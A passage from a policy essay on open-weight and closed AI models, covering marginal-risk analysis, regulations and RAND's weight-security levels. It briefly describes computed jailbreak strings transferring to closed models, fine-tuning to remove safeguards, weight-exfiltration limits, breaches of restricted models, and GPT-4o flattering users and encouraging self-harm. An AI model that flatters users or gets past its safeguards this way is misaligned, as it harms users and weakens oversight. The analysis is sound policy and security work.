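Outsiders find flaws that a company's own staff miss, and they can find more when they have the model's weights. In 2023 researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. Seger and colleagues report that the strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Attackers could copy the method, but the closed developers also learned of a weakness in their own products from people who had no access to those products' weights. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University says the main risks of open models come from the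 same open access that lets more people find and fix their flaws.

Even for software, publishing the code doesn't ensure that anyone will find its flaws. OpenBSD's code is public, yet Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that had been there for 27 years. This doesn't show that secret code is better, since the model found serious flaws in closed operating systems too. Models are harder to inspect than programs, because a programmer can read source code and point to the faulty line, whereas weights are billions or trillions of numbers whose effects researchers only partly understand.

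What happens after someone finds a fault matters at least as much as finding it. Seger and colleagues draw on earlier work by Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who asked when publishing something helps defenders more than attackers. The answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, how many people will help to find a solution, how good the solution is and how easily it spreads. Publishing flaws in ordinary software tends to help defenders, because attackers can often find the flaws without help, while a fix is usually quick to write, solves the whole problem and reaches users through automatic updates.

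Seger and colleagues tentatively expect publication to favour attackers more in AI than in software, though the balance will vary with the model and its use. Once weights are published, an attacker who could not have trained or stolen the model can download it. Fixes take longer than in software and are often partial, because developers may not know what in the model causes the fault. Developers also can't patch the copies people already have. Someone planning an attack has good reason to keep the old version, and some other users won't want the fix either. A software update usually improves the program for its user, but a safety update may remove something the user liked, such as an image generator's ability to produce nude art.

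The comparison does not hold at all for dangerous abilities. Removing a bug makes a program better, but a model's ability to find flaws in Linux is not a mistake for reviewers to remove, and defenders want it for the same reason that attackers do. Reviewers can still discover that a model has such an ability, which is useful to know before release. Discovering it after release may be too late, and people sometimes find new abilities in a model many months after it comes out.

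The signatories' remark about obscurity echoes a rule from 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on keeping the system secret, and that its capture by the enemy should do no harm. Cryptographers now take this to mean that everything about a system can be public except the key. A key is short, and its owner can replace it if it leaks.

By this standard, sceptics are right to call the protection of closed models fragile. Much of it depends on keeping one large file, the weights, secret. If the weights leak, the developer can't replace them as it would a key, because the stolen copy keeps working. But Kerckhoffs wanted ciphers to remain secure even if their workings were exposed, and he did not propose publishing the messages. In a hosted model, the filters and monitoring correspond to the cipher, and the weights are closer to the messages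 it protects. A company could follow the principle by publishing how its safeguards work and inviting outsiders to attack them, while keeping the weights secret.

An open-weight model would satisfy the principle if it stayed harmless even when someone had all its weights. Even people who favour open weights don't think developers have achieved this yet. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, says that open-weight models present unique safety challenges and wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority. Filtering the training data can help, but it is better suited to removing instructions for handling pathogens, which few users need, than to removing skill at finding software flaws, which is hard to separate from skill at programming.

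## The case for judging capability and added risk instead of access

A third group of researchers thinks that keeping a model closed, like filtering its training data, works better against some dangers than others. To them, "open" and "closed" only describe how a developer distributes a model. An open-weight model that can do little more than edit emails poses little danger, while a closed model that can hack into banks is dangerous if its filters are poor. They would judge each model by what it can do and by how much its release would add to the harm people can already cause without it.

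### Marginal risk

Researchers call that addition marginal risk. The best-known method for estimating it comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Many of the paper's 25 authors were academics, but some worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. They adapted the method from threat modelling, which security specialists use to work out who might attack a computer system and how. An analyst goes through six steps for each kind of misuse:

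1. Threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that would be. A lone hacker and a government have very different means.
2. Existing risk: how much of this harm people already cause without open models.
3. Existing defences: what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Added risk: what the open model lets people do that they couldn't do before, or that existing defences wouldn't stop.
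5. Ease of defence: how readily defenders could respond, perhaps with the help of the same model.
6. Uncertainty: what the analysis takes for granted, for example about how fast models will improve.

The estimate of added risk depends heavily on what the analyst compares the model with. An open model that only repeats what is on Wikipedia about a virus adds no risk. Publishing a model's weights may add a good deal of risk compared with offering the same model as a hosted service, but only if the host's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues wanted analysts to check those safeguards rather than assume the closed release is safe.

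One example Kapoor and colleagues gave was the automated search for software flaws. Hackers working alone, in small groups or for a state already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins. Defenders could run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model to find flaws. They doubted that a closed model would be much safer, because its host would struggle to tell an attacker's request from a security engineer's. Defence also looked manageable, since language models were already making fuzzers better. They concluded that the marginal risk was low.

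That conclusion rested on three assumptions stated in the paper: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By the autumn of 2026 there was reason to doubt both the defenders' better access and the stable balance. In November the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese open-weight models. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone could download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

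An analyst who repeated the six steps today would have to count earlier open models and filtered closed models among the existing tools, and the repairs that Glasswing's partners made among the existing defences. An unfiltered model at the level of Mythos Preview could still add much more risk than anything available in 2024, but it is hard to say how much more. The chairmen also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, which shows that criminals do use open models. To know what the model added, we would need to know whether the same attacker would have failed with older tools or a hosted service.

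The method doesn't always favour release. Even in 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people. A single Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 such images, but open image models let people without special skills make images of a particular person, sometimes on a phone, and the guardrails were easy to remove. Kapoor and colleagues saw no feasible way to stop the models themselves from spreading, though they thought online platforms could still act against the images and against models adapted to make them.

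Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six, including the cybersecurity analysis in Seger and colleagues' 2023 paper. The gaps didn't make those studies wrong, but the studies were not enough to show that open models increased the danger. Nor were they evidence that the increase was small. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and can't account for a threat that nobody has thought of.

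### Many small additions

If a policy judges each release only by its marginal risk, every release can pass while the total risk grows too high. Suppose a government lets developers publish any model that raises the expected harm from cyberattacks by no more than 5 per cent over its level at the time. After 15 releases that each add the full 5 per cent, the expected harm has more than doubled. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Its remedy is to decide first how much total risk is tolerable and measure each release against that limit. In this example, a ceiling of 25 per cent above the original level would have ruled out the fifth release.

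The ceiling should apply to harm, since better defences can keep harm down even as models improve. But someone still has to track what models can do in absolute terms, because a model six months behind a very dangerous one may be very dangerous too. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the United States to look at what Chinese models can do as well as how far they trail American ones.

Developers can also use marginal risk as an excuse. If two companies have equally dangerous models and neither has published its weights, whichever publishes first adds a lot of risk. The second can then publish too and truthfully say that it is adding almost none. The first can say that its rival was about to publish anyway, so neither company is held responsible for the total risk.

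If attackers can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, withholding another protects hardly anyone. But this argument holds only if attackers can get the existing model and it is just as useful to them as the new one. A closed model with good filters doesn't qualify, nor does an open model that is much more expensive to run or worse at the dangerous task.

General test scores are a poor basis for such comparisons. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The paper takes this as a sign that companies apply very different standards, but concedes that the benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed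 risk tests. R1's scores therefore could not have proved that publishing a model like Opus 4 would add no risk of such weapons.

### When to withhold the weights

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels want developers to open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. Most models could stay freely available. For a more dangerous model with clear scientific value, developers could let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved users. They could also offer a sandbox, a closed environment where researchers can experiment with a model without getting its weights.

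Özcan and colleagues would have developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be controlled. Brooks proposed the opposite burden of proof, under which governments would need good evidence before restricting a release. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may eventually be too capable for any safe form of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

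Vetted downloads are vulnerable because one careless or dishonest person can leak the weights, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed. A sandbox avoids this problem because users never download the weights, but a model that outsiders can use only in a sandbox is a closed model with better access for researchers.

Another weakness is leaving these decisions to developers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would have regulators or an independent body set the tiers. The scheme considers a model's abilities, how independently it acts, how much damage it could do in its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The most worrying of these factors determines the model's tier. Small teaching models would be open to everyone, and models for research and development might require registration. The weights of models at or near the frontier would never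 be publicly downloadable, so for the strongest models the scheme leads to the same conclusion as the case for restriction.

"Near the frontier" is an awkward threshold because an older model falls behind the frontier when better ones appear, without becoming any less able to do harm. Toh and Jain partly avoid this problem by giving the most weight to tests of dangerous abilities when deciding which models belong in the top tier.

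Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed proposal in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the company the House chairmen call Zhipu. They assess what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together outweigh society's ability to withstand the harm.

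Openness still matters when judging risk. Publishing the weights gives the model to everyone from casual users to teams as well equipped as the developer. Such a team can strip out the safeguards and publish the modified model for people who couldn't have done it themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They leave out the danger of AI escaping human control, because they know of no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

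The difficulty of undoing a mistake with an open model supports the same conclusion. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI returned its hosted model GPT-4o to an earlier version after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

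Testing an open model only as its developer released it isn't enough, because people will change it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues want developers to test their own models before release by retraining them for harmful tasks, and to judge the risk by the worst version a well-resourced team could produce. They cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between models with and without safeguards grows with model size, so such testing matters most for the largest models.

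The results put a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights because even altered versions pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages, gives it only to vetted researchers, or keeps it on its own servers while it considers publishing. In the red zone, it suspends the release because the model has crossed a fixed limit, such as one on helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers should also review periodically whether a series of individually acceptable releases has raised the total risk too far.

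Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the danger of misuse. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A month later, Z.AI's newest open-weight model was found to be comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits. The foreword to the chairmen's report doesn't name the model. If it was GLM-5.3, Z.AI followed a careful process and still published a model with abilities much like those Anthropic had withheld.

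Tse and colleagues expect this kind of disagreement, writing that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model depending on how much risk they tolerate. But the most tolerant developer decides what everyone can download, and other countries have to accept the result. Judging models by capability and added risk would work much better if somebody other than the developer set the limits.

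### What the rules require

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered marginal risk in its study of open-weight models. According to Toh and Jain, the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting these models, but that the government should prepare to monitor them and act as they became more capable. Governments have since adopted or proposed several rules for frontier models.

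| Rule and status | Models covered | Does openness change the duties? | Weight security | Testing | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice (duties apply since August 2025) | General-purpose models, with the strictest duties for those that pose "systemic risk" | Only for models without systemic risk, whose developers have less paperwork | Required until the developer publishes the weights | Evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Serious incidents; the Code allows five days for weight theft |
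| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No | Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights | Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Much as in California | No | Much as in California | Much as in California | Within 72 hours |
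| White House review (voluntary) | American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities | Yes, open models are reportedly exempt | No duty | Government access for up to 30 days | No duty |
| House chairmen's report (recommendations only) | Chinese open-weight models | Yes, the report is about open models | Not applicable, as the weights are public | Systematic evaluation | Sharing of information about threats |

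The European rules come closest to judging models by capability. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators can measure computing power before a model exists, but Toh and Jain point out that it is a coarse guide to ability and becomes less reliable as developers learn to train good models with less of it. Above the threshold, the developer of an open model has to test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, just as a closed developer does. Tse and colleagues note that someone who significantly changes the risks or abilities of an existing model becomes responsible for the new version.

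The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, applies marginal-risk reasoning to the security of model weights. Developers who sign it need not protect the weights of a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little. The Code can do little after weights are public. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open models are hard to monitor, it emphasises pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to the companies that build on them.

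California and New York also make no exception for open models, but their laws depend partly on the developer's size. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million face the most requirements, so a start-up with an equally dangerous model faces fewer. California's law also lets large developers choose their own tests and level of security, as long as they publish what they do and keep to it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to resemble California's law. Congress could still override both laws. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily set aside certain state AI laws.

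An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up the White House review. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must develop a classified test of hacking abilities, and if a model scores high enough, its developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets it. The order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, so it falls short of the mandatory testing Amodei wants. Companies may still feel some pressure to take part. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged later.

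Ramkumar also reported that the framework, which officials completed around the start of August, exempted open models from American companies. Anyone who judges models by capability and added risk would consider this backwards, because testing before release matters most for open models, which nobody can recall afterwards. Weaker open models wouldn't score high enough for review even without the exemption, so it matters only once an American open model has state-of-the-art hacking abilities, which is when a test would be most useful.

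The exemption may not have lasted, since PYMNTS reported in August that the White House was preparing to include powerful open models. Outsiders could not check this, because the government had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown it to the big companies but largely left out open-source developers. Developers who don't know the framework's threshold can't plan for it, and researchers can't tell whether its tests are any good.

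The House chairmen judge models partly by where they come from. Their 12 recommendations, summarised in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This might protect those organisations from hidden faults or dependence on a foreign supplier, but it would not stop criminals from downloading the same models. The chairmen also want companies to keep an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. That would help with open models of any origin, because people can rename and adapt a model until its users no longer know what they are running.

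The chairmen also call for an American open-weight initiative, so they don't object to open weights as such. Of their proposals, the systematic evaluation of Chinese models fits best with judging models by what they can do. But unless Chinese developers agree to share their models before release, American officials will be testing weights that anyone can already download. Defenders could still use the results to learn what to prepare for.

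## Can developers keep restricted models secure?

American officials can test a Chinese open-weight model without asking its developer, since anyone can download it. A closed model differs from an open one only while its developer can keep other people out. Filtering, monitoring and account bans depend on the weights staying on the host's servers and on only approved customers being able to send requests to them. The value of these measures therefore depends partly on how likely someone is to breach the company's security and what that person would gain.

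### Three kinds of breach

News reports use words like "leak" and "breach" for quite different events. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who used Mythos Preview without permission, but there is no sign that they ever had its weights.

Weight theft means copying the file that contains a model's weights. The thief can then do anything with the model that they could do with an open-weight one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, explains that the file is an attractive target because a thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief would also need to know the model's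 architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, but RAND considers that harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

After a theft of this kind, the developer can warn likely victims and improve the safeguards on its own service, but the stolen copy will keep working.

Unauthorised use means running a restricted model on its host's servers without permission, for example with a borrowed login. The intruder gets only the model's answers. They can't retrain the model, and they face whatever safeguards apply to the account. When the host notices, it can end the access by cancelling the login. It can't take back the answers, though, so someone who has spent two weeks collecting working exploits will still have them. A large enough collection of answers could also be useful for distillation.

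An intruder may instead get into the company's other systems, such as its email, personnel records or customer lists. This doesn't let them use the model. The company can close the gap and change its passwords, but the intruder keeps what they have read. Customer data matters a great deal to customers, but the loss of research know-how is more important for the model's safety. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats this know-how as something to protect separately. It is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it is short enough to pass on in a brief conversation or read off a screen. A rival who learns a better training method can build a stronger model of its own without stealing any weights.

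An intrusion can also be a first step toward stealing model weights, because messages and documents may contain passwords or show where the company keeps the weights. A statement that an intruder took no weights is therefore reassuring mainly if the company also knows what else the intruder saw.

### RAND's five security levels

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against other kinds of targets. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defined a security level for each.

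| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor logins, regular software updates, a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
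| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can carry out more than 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, eight independent layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3, a company must assume that an attacker may already have a staff login or be a member of staff, so it has to limit what even an authorised person can do with the weights.

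From SL4 upwards, the company can no longer trust software alone to enforce these limits. One measure is a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This can slow a theft while still letting answers out, because answers are tiny compared with the weights. With a cap of one megabyte a second, about 200 answers of 800 words each could leave every second. A thief who took over the whole connection would need 32 days to copy 2.8 terabytes of weights, the size of Kimi K3's at one byte per weight, and someone might notice in that time. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hamper normal work. In January 2026, researchers showed that thieves could compress the weights before sending them out, which might shorten a theft from months to days.

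RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level covers, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. It didn't think anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a problem for a company that sells access to its model, because customers have to reach the model over the internet. A company can better isolate a model it doesn't sell, but its own researchers will still want to use it.

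Developers also have to start some of the work early, because SL5 may require purpose-built data centres and special hardware that take years to plan and build. A company that waits until it has trained a model worth a top-priority operation to steal will have to protect it with the facilities and hardware it already has.

The levels are a rough guide, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a way of certifying compliance. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A single grade can also hide weak points. Excellent protection against hackers is little help if an employee takes a bribe or a forgotten copy of the weights is on a less secure machine.

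### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says the newspaper's two sources, both familiar with the matter, placed the companies "at or just below" level 3 on RAND's scale. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) has the same wording and notes that the rating applies to the companies, not to particular models.

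Other coverage makes the rating sound lower. The summary of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3, although the article itself puts them "at or below" it. The summary is closer to the view of Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House. Rosen has looked into how well the two companies protect themselves, and told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Most likely, Rosen ruled out level 3 while the reviews allowed for it.

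Whether a company fully meets level 3 or falls just short makes no difference to the danger from China, since level 3 isn't enough to stop a capable state. It does matter for criminals and disgruntled employees, because fully meeting level 3 should usually stop them, but falling just short may leave a gap that one of them can find.

Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, because outsiders may not know about some of the company's defences or some of its weaknesses. But Anthropic had already conceded the main point in August, in a risk report that Faisal quotes. It said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which include all its strongest models. It described two threats as "out of scope"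 for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack. It added that no other frontier developer met that standard either.

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is also a reason to doubt that Anthropic fully meets level 3, which is supposed to cover insiders. The gap matters more if many people count as sophisticated insiders. They could include some people outside the company, because AI developers often rent computers from cloud providers, whose staff may be able to access the machines that run the models.

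*Closing the AI Security Gap* also places the frontier companies at roughly level 3. So the reviews, an independent analysis and one of the companies broadly agree that a capable state could probably steal the weights if it tried hard enough. We can't tell from this whether any state has tried.

The companies have practical reasons for not going further. Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta says these measures could slow the development of new models. A company that adopted them alone could fall behind its rivals, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required" to. Rosen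 wants the government to help by giving them classified assessments of the threats they face.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff in 2025, and that it sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. Anthropic gave security as one reason for delaying the training of its next model in November 2026. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team argues that defending against states is a solvable problem but that the companies haven't solved it yet.

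### What intruders have reached so far

As of early December 2026, no theft of a current closed frontier model's weights is publicly known. The best-known leaks are older. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of an early customer. RAND counts at least one of these leaks, and perhaps both, as a permanent loss of control over a model that was then among the best.

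Like Meta, Mistral had already given copies to outsiders, so neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's own servers.

The most serious known case of unauthorised use involved Mythos Preview, which only Project Glasswing's partners were supposed to have at the time. The intruders belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group combined that person's login with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, and guessed the model's web address. They gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* says Bloomberg first reported the intrusion on 21 April. A source had shown Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration.

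The group apparently did nothing more harmful than build simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg's source said the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises Anthropic's August risk report, which describes what was probably the same breach. In this account, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. They had a way in for several weeks, including about two in which they could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned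 of the breach in April from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data, or got into the company's core networks. The month, the contractors and the two weeks match Bloomberg's story, though that story involved a borrowed login, which is slightly different from a flaw that yields a key.

If it was the same breach, the company took two weeks to discover it, with outside help, and then an hour and a half to contain it. If the intruders had stolen the model's weights, the company could not have cut off their access. The outcome was mild largely because of who the intruders were. A hostile intelligence service with the same access could have spent those two weeks collecting flaws in the software that banks and power companies use.

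David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, went further, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get into Mythos, China already had. The case doesn't show that this opinion is correct. A contractor's login let the group send requests to the model, and China may well have found a similar way in, but the login didn't give the group the weights. Lindner had better grounds for saying that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made some kind of leak almost inevitable. The group came in through a contractor that tested the model, not through one of those partners, so even more people had access than the list of partners suggested.

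Intrusions into other systems have been more common. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The public learned of this only in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it. In 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, details of the model turned up in a database that anyone could open.

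In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards for security research. The intrusion probably mattered less for the safety of Anthropic's models than the Mythos case, since the agents never used a restricted model.

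On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November, and the accusation remains unproven. If it is true, the device could have picked up research know-how that people share in conversation, and protecting the weights would not have prevented that.

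### What the lack of reported thefts tells us

This record includes only what became public, so it can't establish that weights are hard to steal. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Intrusions by advanced hacking groups also tend to last for years before anyone discovers them. Today's best models are only months old, so any theft of their weights may not have been discovered yet.

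Weight theft would be particularly easy to miss, because the original file stays in place and the model keeps working for customers. A developer that does notice may tell only the authorities. Reporting duties like the one in the EU's Code of Practice don't help when the company hasn't noticed the theft.

Unless thefts of models usually come to light, the absence of public reports is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Suppose we thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a state had stolen a particular model, and a one in five chance that such a theft would have become public by now. Hearing nothing should then lower our estimate to about 8 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is invented, but a different starting estimate wouldn't change much either.

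The public record is better evidence about thefts by leakers and criminals than about thefts by states. Whoever copied LLaMA put it on the public internet, and a criminal group might try to sell a stolen model or demand a ransom for it. Thefts like these tend to become known, so we can be fairly confident that no current frontier model is circulating among criminals. A state would have strong reasons to keep a theft secret, both to preserve its advantage and to avoid revealing how it got in. Those reasons aren't evidence that a state has stolen a model, but they mean the public record can't rule it out.

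### Whether it matters who steals the weights

People who favour restriction can reply that theft by one party is very different from release to everyone. If Chinese intelligence had a copy of Mythos 5, a ransomware gang still couldn't download it. The thief would probably guard the file about as carefully as Anthropic does, possibly more.

This reply is right about criminals, and it changes the estimate. In the earlier illustration, a 30 per cent chance of theft raised the expected number of attacks with a closed model from 6 to about 22, assuming the thief would spread the weights among attackers. If only a third of thieves do so, the expected number falls to about 11, plus any attacks by thieves who keep the weights to themselves.

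Those additional attacks could be the worst, because the most likely thief is a capable state. Security at or near level 3 keeps out most other attackers, so those who get through will mostly be working for governments. China in particular has a long record of stealing technology. Researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, have catalogued more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. A state can also afford the computing power to run the model at scale, and has experts who can build on its output.

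This is the outcome that some supporters of restriction most want to prevent. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, ranks the danger of authoritarian governments having the most powerful AI above the danger of misuse by others. By that ranking, China secretly stealing Anthropic's best model could be worse than a developer publishing a weaker one. Publishing the best model wouldn't help, since China would then get it without stealing it. Security that can stop a state would help, but Anthropic says that neither it nor any other frontier developer has that yet.

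When a state secretly steals a model, the rest of the world may go on assuming that only approved customers can use it. In that respect theft is worse than publication, because after publication, defenders know what attackers have and can run the same model against their own systems. If a state had secretly copied Mythos Preview on 7 April, Anthropic's partners would still have had about nine weeks' start on criminals, but none on that state, and they wouldn't have known it.

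How much a state would gain from stealing a model also depends on what it already has. China's own developers are only months behind, so a stolen copy of a model already on sale might save them a few months. Companies' unreleased models would be more valuable to steal, because they are stronger than any on sale.

Governments also fail to keep secrets. The US National Security Agency discovered a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it for its own use, until hackers obtained the agency's tools and published them in 2017. Within weeks, other attackers had built the flaw into WannaCry, ransomware that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, by the count RAND cites. Microsoft had released a repair for Windows before the attack, though many users hadn't installed it. If a government stole a model and then lost it in the same way, no repair could disable the copies.

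## How well access controls separate attackers from defenders

Even when nobody steals the weights, a host has to decide which requests to answer, and it can help someone who means harm or refuse someone who doesn't. Both mistakes are likely in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A criminal needs a working exploit to get into a hospital's network, and the hospital's engineer may need one to prove that a flaw is serious enough to justify shutting the system down for repairs.

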